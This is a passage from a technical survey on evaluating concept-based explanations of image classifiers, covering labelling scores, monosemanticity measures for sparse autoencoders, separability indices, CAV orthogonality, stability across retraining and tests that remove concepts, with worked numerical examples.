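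Suppose a unit responds only to the light bars on police vans. It is active on 500 of the 800 light-bar pixels in the collection and nowhere else, so its score for "light bar" is 500/800, or 0.63. If nobody has outlined the light bars, the closest label might be "van". Suppose vans cover 50,000 pixels, including their light bars. The score then drops to 500/50,000, or 0.01, and the unit falls below the cut-off and counts as uninterpretable, although a person would easily recognise the concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set".

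The limited vocabulary also affected their check with human raters, who saw 15 highlighted patches for each unit and decided whether a label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units in that layer. All these percentages exclude units that people could not name, so they overstate how many units in a layer have a good label.

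*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a 2023 critique of the method, objects that only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cut-off, even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable. Part of the reason is that the active region covers only 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 5% of the area, the overlap can't be much more than 0.1, however well the unit detects it. Bau and colleagues also found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore safer for comparing networks than for claiming that a particular unit means "wheel". The critique's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise anything.

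A network's predictions can stay the same while its score falls sharply. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned each unit into a mixture of the others. No information was lost, because the later layers can undo the rotation exactly, but the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%.

### Different pictures give different labels

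The labels also depend on which pictures researchers use. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of a scene classifier with each of two datasets from Broden. For 60 units, the two labels were very different. One unit was labelled "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. These differences don't usually seem to come from polysemantic units responding to both concepts, because the label from one dataset generally scored below 0.04 on the other.

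Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem with CAVs. For 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each of the two datasets. The CAVs detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in one dataset and 0.5% of those in the other. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the ones the model trained on, although few suitable collections exist.

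Another of their findings casts doubt on whether the network has learned the concepts at all. They trained simple classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a network's activations, and compared the results with how well a scene classifier recognised its own classes. They scored both from 0 to 100, with higher scores when pictures that show the concept or class rank above pictures that don't. The median was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, but one method explained it mainly with five concepts that scored lower: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

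Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They argue that if the network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first finding the toilet. The rule seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If three independent detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The comparison also favours the classes, because an entire network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a simple classifier on top of a network trained for something else. The low score for "screen door" is still a good reason to doubt that the network relies on screen doors, but the score for "toilet" is much weaker evidence.

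### Similarity according to another network

A score needs no labels if it only measures whether the pictures that activate an item look alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use a separate network to judge this. Their Monosemanticity Score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs that both activate the item strongly:

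$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The number $a_n$ is the item's activation for picture $n$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the activations of pictures $n$ and $m$ in the separate network. Pach and colleagues mainly use DINOv2 as this network.

Suppose an item's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 for two photos of wheels, 0.1 for a photo of a face, and 0 for everything else. The similarity is 0.9 between the two wheels, and 0.1 and 0.2 between the face and the first and second wheel, respectively. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score, a weighted average of the similarities, is 0.746/0.98, or 0.76. Without the weights it would be 0.4. The face has less effect on the weighted score because it barely activates the item.

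The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, so the same item in a collection of 1,000 pictures would score about 0.0000015. Pach and colleagues report scores as high as 1.00, which fits the weighted average they describe but not the printed formula.

In each layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE unit scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons. To test whether people agreed with the score, they showed 71 participants the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions and took the majority. People chose the unit with the higher score 79.0% of the time, if gaps of every size from 0 to 0.9 are given equal weight.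 Agreement was 93.5% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9, but 55.7% for gaps below 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Good methods often differ by amounts this small. For CLIP and ImageNet at the strictest sparsity, the better of the two training methods that Jacquier and colleagues proposed raised the average score from 0.498 to 0.526. Averaging over thousands of items can reliably reveal a difference of 0.028, but the study with participants gives little reason to think that anyone would notice it. The same method raised the score much more for a supervised vision transformer, from 0.346 to 0.474.

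Jacquier and colleagues also checked their results with class purity, the share of an item's activating pictures that belong to its most common class. In the CLIP example, purity rose from 0.220 to 0.278. This supports the claim that the items became more selective, but purity is a questionable measure of a good concept, because a "wheel" item that responds equally to cars, vans, buses and bicycles would have a purity of only 0.25.

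MS itself measures only within-concept consistency, so it doesn't penalise near-identical examples or duplicate items.

The score also depends on the network used to measure similarity, so two scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same network. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average cosine similarity between two pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model trained on pictures and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. CLIP's activations point in similar directions whatever the pictures show. An MS of 0.5 is therefore no better than average with CLIP, but far above average with DINOv3.

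### A score without labels or an outside network

To avoid this dependence, Filus and Pokuciński compare pictures by the SAE items they activate. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) takes the pictures for which an item is more active than its average in training. For each pair of these pictures, it divides the number of items active in both by the number active in at least one:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

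$A$ and $B$ are the sets of active items for the two pictures. The item's score is the average over many such pairs.

Suppose three pictures activate a "wheel" item. A police van also activates "logo", "asphalt" and "window", a second van activates "logo", "asphalt" and "tree", and a horse-drawn cart activates "horse", "grass" and "fence". The two vans share three of five items, which gives 0.6. Each van shares only "wheel" with the cart, out of seven items, which gives 0.14. The average over the three pairs is 0.30. Replacing the cart with another van would raise the score without making the item any better at detecting wheels. TMS therefore measures how similar the settings are as well as the examples, so a concept that appears in many different settings scores lower. Filus and Pokuciński suggest that TMS is most useful for natural pictures, where related things tend to occur together.

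The correlation between TMS and MS across an SAE's items ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the SAE. It was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3 but often much lower for those trained on CLIP, as one would expect if CLIP distorts MS. In one example from DINOv3, an item for a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food got a TMS of 0.05, compared with an MS of about 0.3.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of deleting the items most relevant to a class. SAEs with higher average scores generally lost more accuracy on that class. TMS was the better predictor for CLIP and MS for DINOv3. But SAEs that use fewer items per picture tended to have both higher TMS and larger losses from the first few deletions, so sparsity may explain part of the relationship. They ran no test with participants, so it is unknown how well TMS agrees with human judgement.

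### Names, ratings and predictions from language models

A set of pictures can look alike without showing anything that people would call a concept. In *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts with Objects and Language*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) addressed this with SOLaCE, which attaches words to automatically discovered concepts and scores how meaningful they are. They report high agreement with human judgements of coherence, and released 2,600 human ratings of concepts. They also found that such scores can improve on purely visual measures even when the only words available are object names.

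Another option is to rate the pictures on a fixed scale. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) sets out a scale from 1 to 10 that a person or a vision-language model could apply to seven rows of highlighted pictures. A score of 10 means one clear concept fits every row, and 2 or 3 means the rows share only a loose theme or fall into three or more groups. An item gets 4 or 5 if about half the rows share a concept, or if the rows form two groups of similar size. An item that responds to wheels and assorted clutter can therefore get the same rating as a polysemantic one that responds to wheels and faces.

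A stricter test is whether a description of an item is good enough to predict where the item will respond. Researchers first used this test, called the autointerpretability score (AIS), on language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to pictures. A language model called Gemma does much the same task as their participants did, but it works from a vision-language model's written description of each square. It first works out what the item responds to, then uses its own explanation to predict the item's strength in each square of new pictures. The score is again the correlation between the predicted strengths $p_i$ and the actual strengths $t_i$:

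$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. Suppose four squares show sky, a van door, the edge of a wheel and a whole wheel, and the item's strengths on them are 0, 0, 5 and 10 in turn. Someone who thinks the item means "wheel" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 10 and score 0.90. Someone who thinks it means "vehicle" might predict 0, 10, 10 and 10 and score only 0.52. The test thus penalises a description that is true of the pictures but too broad.

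When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the squares, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares show. A larger language model didn't necessarily help. Gemma with 26 billion parameters scored 0.33 on this SAE, the same as the version with 4 billion.

The evidence that AIS agrees with people is thin. Chiaburu and colleagues compared Gemma's predictions with their participants' and found a correlation of 0.62 between the scores for individual pictures (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The comparison used 14 pictures and only the two items from their participant study. It suggests that pictures difficult for people are also difficult for Gemma. But using the score to find understandable concepts requires knowing whether Gemma and people rank different items in the same order, and two items can't establish that.

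Gemma also predicted better than the participants, with scores of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. A language model that is better than people at this task may give a high score to an item that most people would not understand.

### When the scores disagree

If two scores both measured how well people understand concepts, the same SAEs should usually do well on both. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated seven common measures, including MS and AIS, for their 27 SAEs. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and all three involved how often items are active or how their directions are arranged in feature space. MS and AIS did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

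The choice of score can decide which method appears better. For one vision transformer and 100 ImageNet classes, the basic type of SAE averaged 0.081 on MS and 0.21 on AIS. Another type, which picks its items one at a time, had a lower MS (0.010) but twice the AIS (0.42).

Some of this disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated MS. Their averages ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, whereas Pach and colleagues reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for similar SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that they trained on patches instead of whole pictures, but dividing by the number of pairs, as in the printed formula, would also produce very low scores and would favour items that are active more often. Consistent with this, for all nine combinations of vision model and picture collection, MS was highest for the type of SAE whose items were active in about half of all patches and lowest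 for the type whose items were active in less than 1%. If they used the printed formula, the lack of correlation with AIS is not good evidence against MS as Pach and colleagues used it.

### A benchmark for measures of polysemanticity

When two scores conflict, it is hard to tell which is wrong without a correct answer to compare them with. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, propose a test that doesn't need a correct answer. They prove that if an SAE has to use fewer items or rebuild the activations more accurately, the lowest polysemanticity it can achieve stays the same or rises. They infer that a valid measure of polysemanticity should follow this trend across a collection of SAEs.

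Suppose one SAE uses 20 items per input with an error of 0.1, and another uses 50 items with an error of 0.2. The first meets tighter limits on both, so under the test it should be at least as polysemantic as the second. A measure is wrong if it ranks them in the opposite order. An ideal measure would never be wrong, and a random one would be wrong half the time. Mencattini and colleagues also calculate a rank correlation across the whole collection, which should be close to +1.

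They applied both checks to nine widely used scores for SAEs trained on the activations of the language model Gemma. The table shows the worst of the nine and the three that did best on TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of items, whereas ReLU SAEs let the number vary.

| Score | Errors, TopK | Correlation, TopK | Errors, ReLU | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 89% | −0.68 | 99% | −0.63 |
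| Absorption | 48% | +0.18 | 77% | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 44% | +0.21 | 41% | −0.11 |
| Sparse Probing | 35% | +0.19 | 71% | −0.30 |

None of the nine scores clearly passed. AutoInterp, which uses a language model to judge the items and is by far the most expensive, did worst on both types of SAE. Simpler scores such as Sparse Probing, which measures how well a few items can detect a labelled concept, did better. But even these followed the expected trend only weakly for TopK SAEs, and all nine had negative correlations for ReLU SAEs.

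The test is stricter than the theorem behind it. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity possible within given limits, but a trained SAE may be far from the best possible one. In the example, the SAE with 50 items might have trained badly and be worse in every respect, including polysemanticity. The test would then count a perfectly accurate measure as wrong on that pair. If such pairs are common in the collection, a high error rate doesn't show that AutoInterp is a bad measure. Mencattini and colleagues themselves describe the results as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

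The benchmark also covers only language-model SAEs and includes none of the scores based on image regions or on similarity between pictures. AutoInterp's poor result is a reason to be cautious about AIS, its closest counterpart for pictures, but AIS adds a step in which a model describes each square in words, and nobody has tested it in the same way. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that better measures may require data in which researchers control the concepts.

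## Measuring consistency and separability in the network's feature space

Researchers can also measure consistency and separability in the feature space of the network they want to explain, without a second network or a language model. In this space, the examples of a consistent concept lie close together, and separable concepts have gaps between them.

### Spread, gaps and the Dunn index

The spread of a concept is the average distance between its examples, or the distance between the two that are furthest apart. The gap between two concepts is the smallest distance from an example of one to an example of the other. Neither number means much alone, because activations are larger in some layers than in others. A gap of 6 is wide between clusters that measure 2 across, but negligible between clusters that measure 50. The Dunn index, which comes from cluster analysis and dates from 1973, therefore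 divides the smallest gap between any two clusters by the width of the widest cluster:

$$D = \frac{\min_{i \neq j}\, \mathrm{gap}(C_i, C_j)}{\max_k\, \mathrm{width}(C_k)}$$

Suppose a feature space has two dimensions, with two patches of stripes at (0,0) and (0,2) and two patches of grass at (6,0) and (6,2). The smallest gap between clusters is 6 and the widest cluster measures 2, so the index is 6/2 = 3. If the discovery method also returns a second grass concept, with patches at (7,0) and (7,2), the smallest gap drops to 1 and the index to 0.5. One pair of near-duplicate concepts therefore lowers the score of the whole set, even though no cluster has become less consistent and stripes are as far from grass as before.

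*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) adapts the index to vision concepts in two ways. The first version scores each concept separately, dividing the gap to the nearest example of any other concept by the average distance between the concept's own examples. In the toy space, stripes still score 3 and both grass concepts score 0.5, so this version shows which concepts are poorly separated. The second version compares two concepts at a time, dividing the gap between them by the largest distance between any two examples of the combined pair. Stripes and the first grass concept then score 6/√40, or 0.95, and the two grass concepts score 1/√5, or 0.45. Unlike the first version's score, this one can't exceed 1, because the gap is itself a distance between two examples of the pair.

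A weakness of both versions is that the gap depends on just two examples. Adding pictures can narrow it but never widen it, so larger collections tend to get lower scores. A single labelling error can also ruin the result. If someone labels the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, the gap between the two concepts is close to zero, however far apart the other cars and trucks are. Mikriukov and colleagues found such double labels in MS COCO, the photo collection they used most.

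### A separate vector for every picture

To get a cluster of points for a named concept, Mikriukov and colleagues compute a local concept embedding for each picture. For a photo in which someone has outlined a car, for example, they look for one weight per channel of a layer, so that the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps is high inside the outline and low outside it. The embedding is the list of these weights. A CAV is a single vector for a whole collection of pictures, so it averages out differences between them that a cluster of embeddings can reveal.

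Mikriukov and colleagues applied this to four classifiers and two object detectors, which are networks that also locate objects in a picture. In the detectors, "car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars. The classifiers showed only the first two groups, perhaps because they had trained on ImageNet, where the main object usually fills much of the photo. All six networks poorly separated cars, trucks and buses from one another, as well as buses from trains and cats from dogs. Some also poorly separated boats and elephants, both of which often appear near water. For the vehicles, Mikriukov and colleagues blame labelling errors and the breadth of "truck", which covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

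They also measured purity, here the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common concept. On MS COCO, average purity ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, depending on the network and the layer. Purity in the classifiers was highest in the last layer tested. In one detector, DETR, it rose from 0.40 to 0.48 and then fell to 0.22 over the three layers tested. A separability score therefore describes a concept at a particular layer, not in the whole network.

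Purity was higher on PASCAL VOC, another photo collection, where it reached 0.72. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to simpler scenes and labels. However, their procedure also divided the PASCAL VOC embeddings into more clusters (about 24 to 28, compared with 17 to 21 for MS COCO), although the number of concepts was about the same. Smaller clusters tend to be purer (a cluster with one member always has a purity of 1), so the extra clusters may explain part of the difference.

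These embeddings measure consistency only indirectly, because each one captures what distinguishes the concept from the background of its own picture. The same cat could get different embeddings on a sofa and on a lawn. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this useful for finding networks that rely on backgrounds, but a widely spread cluster may result from varied surroundings instead of varied cats.

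### Angles between concept directions

When a concept is a direction, such as a CAV, researchers use angles instead of gaps. They measure these with cosine similarity, which is negative if two CAVs point in opposing directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, score how separate a concept is from $n-1$ others by its average cosine, ignoring the sign:

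$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|$$

A CAV whose cosines with three others are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. A perfect score of 1 means it is perpendicular to all of them.

Erogullari and colleagues computed CAVs for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar CAVs, which they call entangled. This can happen even if the network keeps the concepts apart. Suppose it stores "beard" and "necktie" on two perpendicular axes, with a value of 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not. Half the people in the photos have beards and half wear neckties, but 80% of the bearded people wear one, compared with 20% of the others. Their type of CAV points, in effect, from the average of the photos without the concept to the average of those with it. The beard CAV is then (1,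 0.6), the necktie CAV is (0.6, 1), and their cosine is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88. A high cosine may therefore come from the photos used to compute the CAVs rather than from the network.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on three versions of Elements, a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes, varying how often two concepts occurred together. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. They became slightly similar when triangles were the only red shapes. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarity, so a CAV for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

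Entanglement can also distort TCAV scores. In the network trained on pictures where only triangles were red, "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it may still have used it. Every red shape was a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence of a triangle would have made no mistakes as a result.

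### What perpendicular directions guarantee

If two directions are perpendicular, moving the activations along the first doesn't change how far they extend along the second:

$$(a + \varepsilon v_1) \cdot v_2 = a \cdot v_2 \quad \text{if } v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0$$

Separability is useful to anyone who wants to add or remove one concept without disturbing another. Erogullari and colleagues adjusted their concept activation vectors (CAVs) to be nearly perpendicular, then tested them in an image generator. Adding the original "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and glasses, whereas the adjusted direction mostly added just the necktie.

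They also tested removing a concept's direction from a classifier's activations. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photos of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. A white box appeared in half the photos with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction made the classifier much less accurate on ordinary photos, because it removed related concepts as well. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the classifier did well on both ordinary photos and photos with a timestamp added.

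The guarantee holds only at the layer where the directions are perpendicular, since later layers can mix the two concepts again. A high orthogonality score also doesn't show that the directions are meaningful. In a space with 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so a set of random directions would score above 0.96. Erogullari and colleagues note that pushing directions too strongly towards right angles can stop them from detecting their concepts. Directions for the same concept can also be almost perpendicular, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they trained CAVs on two datasets.

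*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect right angles between some concepts. It studies simple linear classifiers that are trained on some combinations of concepts and must recognise all the others. The classifiers must also give the same probabilities whichever suitable set of combinations they were trained on. For concepts with two possible values and a standard training method, the paper proves that a picture's activations must then be a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. The change in activations from one value of a concept to the other must also be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. Conversely, a network with this structure can generalise in this way.

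The theorem requires the directions for different properties, such as colour and shape, to be perpendicular, but not those for values of the same property, such as "red" and "blue". In pretrained CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, Uselis and colleagues found average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different properties, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. But sums of separate parts, one for each property, accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the activations, so these models only partly have the predicted structure.

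### Stability across layers and training runs

A concept's cluster or direction is a poor basis for an explanation if it changes with the choice of layer or when training is repeated. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs from two layers consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's, for every picture. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats each time the first CAV is added. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, even a vector optimised to match the earlier layer's "striped" CAV didn't reproduce its effect, although ordinary "striped" CAVs came closer than random ones.

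The definition is so strict that a concept can fail it without becoming a different concept. A more useful test is whether the layers lead to the same conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues give a concept and class a score of 1 if the TCAV scores from all layers are on the same side of the random baseline, and 0 if they are evenly split. With four layers, a three-to-one split scores 0.5. The average was 0.868 for 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower. In a late layer, stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but not in earlier layers, even though the CAVs detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer. Someone who tested only one layer could therefore reach either conclusion.

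Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation because their training starts from random weights. In Colin and colleagues' study, only about half the items for CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match after retraining. *FaCT* reports stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, and compares them with a published score of 0.5. But *FaCT*'s scores compare SAEs with different sparsity settings, while the published score compares different random starts, so the higher scores don't show that *FaCT*'s concepts are more stable across random starts.

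*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained each SAE configuration from ten random starts and found that the choice of start could substantially change how well a single item detected a concept, though the overall trends stayed the same.

Most other evidence comes from language models, and it suggests that smaller SAEs are more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of items between runs of an SAE with only 15 items, and quotes an earlier figure of about 30% for large SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) made dictionaries from different random starts more alike by linking the weights that detect each item to those that rebuild the activations from it. It also attributes the apparent stability of another design, archetypal SAEs, to runs that began from the same initial values.

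An item may fail to reappear even though the network represents the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable items contributed little individually but together reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Suppose the wheels in a collection fill a three-dimensional subspace. Two SAEs might each describe it with three perpendicular items, but at different angles, so that no item from one has a cosine above 0.67 with any item from the other. If a match requires a cosine of 0.7, as in the 15-item study, none of the items match, even though both sets describe the same subspace. If the finding also holds for vision models, it supports Vielhaben and colleagues' idea of treating a concept as a subspace.

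All these SAE comparisons test whether a method finds the same concepts when it is rerun on the same network. They don't show whether a newly trained network would learn the same concepts. *FaCT* notes that many concepts recurred at similar depths in different types of network, but its stability scores don't measure this.

### Whose similarity the numbers measure

Some recent purity and separation scores don't use the explained model's feature space. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) compare lists of concepts for 200 bird species. They feed the concepts and the species' names to CLIP's text encoder, which turns text into vectors, and average the concept vectors for each species. Purity is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector for the species' name. Separation is one minus the cosine similarity between two species' averages, averaged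 over all pairs of species. A language model also judges whether each concept is associated with its species.

| Method | Purity | Separation | Concepts judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.07 | 86% |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Caption Bottleneck Models | 0.52 | 0.16 | 92% |

HybridCBM's concepts are by far the most separate, but fewer than half of them were relevant. Cagliyan and colleagues point out that its training pushes concepts towards right angles, which automatically raises the separation score. A low score is also less worrying than it looks, since many birds share features such as a short beak or brown wings. The scores measure how CLIP represents the wording of the concepts, not how the classifiers separate the birds. For example, the method that Cagliyan and colleagues propose classifies written descriptions with a different language model, RoBERTa.

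Measuring distances in the explained network avoids this problem, but, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged, things that are close together in the network may not look similar to people. MCD defines its concepts by their geometry, yet people had trouble telling them apart. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of photos of people playing baseball, they got photos of people doing other sports, including skiing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network whose last layer groups classes by their typical backgrounds, while a standard dictionary of word relations groups them by zoology.

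Defenders of these measures can reply that an explanation should describe the network, including how it differs from people. If a network hardly distinguishes trucks from cars, a developer needs to know that, and a score based on human judgement would hide it. Lee and colleagues also want explanations to expose unwanted associations, such as one between aprons and women. This is a good argument for using distances in the network's feature space to study the network, but not for treating a high score as evidence that people will understand a concept.

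Distance is also an imperfect description of the network. In the toy space with stripes and one grass concept, halving every horizontal coordinate and doubling the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves all predictions unchanged but lowers the Dunn index from 3 to 1.5. Like the reconstruction error of an SAE, distances and angles count every direction equally, so two concepts can be far apart even when the difference between them has no effect on the prediction.

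### Overlapping and nested concepts

Requiring separability is reasonable for removing duplicate concepts, but harder to defend for concepts that are related in the world. Lee and colleagues point out that "car" usually occurs with "wheel", which includes "round", so changing "round" would affect all three.

The Dunn index works badly for such relations. Every van is a vehicle, so if the examples of "vehicle" include the same vans as the examples of "van", the gap between the two sets is zero and so is the index. A method that correctly found both the general concept and the specific one would get the worst possible score. Wheels are parts of cars, not kinds of car, so patches of wheels needn't coincide with patches of whole cars. But most photos of cars also show wheels, so CAVs trained on whole photos are likely to be entangled. Cosine similarity also can't show which concept contains the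 other, because it is the same in both directions.

Lee and colleagues therefore argue for representing concepts as regions or distributions instead of single vectors. The region for "van" can then lie inside the region for "vehicle", and the regions of concepts that share examples can overlap. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that every combination of concepts can occur. That assumption holds for color and shape, but not for "van" and "vehicle", because every van is a vehicle.

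Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether CAVs show the expected relations. For example, the CAVs for "blue" and "sky" should be related, and in pictures of skin lesions, those for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in opposing directions. This is more sensible than requiring every pair of CAVs to be at right angles, though a network that has learned something unexpected would also fail the check.

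A better requirement might be that a network can tell two concepts apart wherever one occurs without the other. "Wheel" and "car" could pass, because bicycles have wheels and some photos of cars don't show any. The two grass concepts would fail if patches had been assigned to them at random. But the test needs pictures that show one concept without the other, so it couldn't determine whether concepts that always occur together, like the police logo and light bar, are separable.

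## Testing necessity by removing concepts

Two concepts can be easy to recognise and far apart in feature space even if neither affects a prediction. Researchers test whether a concept is necessary by removing it and running the model again. The main difficulty is removing the concept without changing anything else.

### Why a TCAV score doesn't show necessity

TCAV tests only tiny increases in a concept, so a concept like asphalt can get a high score without being necessary. A necessary concept can also get a low score. Suppose a model's zebra score rises with the strength of the stripes until that strength reaches 1, then stays level. In a photo with stripes of strength 3, a small increase has no effect, so the photo lowers the TCAV score for stripes. But removing the stripes would take away everything they added to the zebra score, which could change the prediction.

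Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, compared TCAV scores with the effects of complete changes. They trained a classifier on CelebA, whose labels include "attractive", and used an image generator to add or remove one facial feature at a time. For people the classifier had labelled "not attractive", the table shows how often each edit changed the label to "attractive" and the TCAV score for the same change. To score removals, the researchers reversed the concept's direction.

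| Edit | Women: answer changed | Women: TCAV score | Men: answer changed | Men: TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 3.4% | 0.995 | 0.3% | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 8.5% | 0.011 | 21.4% | 0.011 |
| Add a pointy nose | 35.0% | 0.660 | 30.6% | 0.646 |
| Remove a big nose | 57.4% | 0.745 | 14.7% | 0.714 |

A small step towards arched eyebrows raised the score for almost every woman, but giving women arched eyebrows rarely changed the answer. This would happen if the score rose without crossing the boundary between the two answers. The figures for removing arched eyebrows need another explanation. Removing them changed the answer to "attractive" for 21.4% of men, which must have raised their scores, yet according to TCAV, a small step away from arched eyebrows raised the score for only 1.1% of men. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the CAV had picked up other features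 that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. The two groups of photos also differ somewhat, because the edits cover only young people and the TCAV scores cover all ages.

### Removing and adding concepts in order

Ghorbani and colleagues checked ACE's ranking of concepts with two measures borrowed from research on important pixels. The smallest destroying set is the smallest set of concepts whose removal makes the model predict the wrong class. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest set of concepts that is enough on its own for the model to predict the right class.

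They took 1,000 ImageNet validation photos from the 100 classes they had studied and cut each one into segments at several resolutions. They assigned each segment to the concept whose examples were closest to it in feature space. They then removed concepts from the photos in order of importance, highest TCAV score first, and in a separate test added them in the same order. For comparison, they repeated both tests in random order and in reverse order.

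Removing the top five concepts made the model misclassify more than 80% of the photos it had got right. The top five alone were enough "to reach within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means at least 80% of it. On that reading, if the model had originally classified 750 of the 1,000 photos correctly, it would get more than 600 of those 750 wrong without the top five concepts, and at least 600 photos right with only those five.

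This procedure tries the first concept, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Despite the names of the measures, it doesn't search for the smallest sets. If removing only the first and fifth concepts would have been enough, the procedure still counts five. Removing five concepts was enough to change most predictions, but removing fewer might have been enough too.

The result also shows only that the model needed the set as a whole, which doesn't mean it needed every concept in it. Suppose a model recognises a police van as long as it can find either the logo or the siren lights, and the other three concepts in the top five are asphalt, sky and trees. Removing all five changes the prediction, even though three of them make no difference. Measuring accuracy after each removal doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order. If researchers remove the logo first,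 accuracy drops only when they remove the lights too, so the lights seem decisive. In the opposite order, the logo seems decisive. To test whether one concept is necessary, researchers have to remove it while leaving everything else in place.

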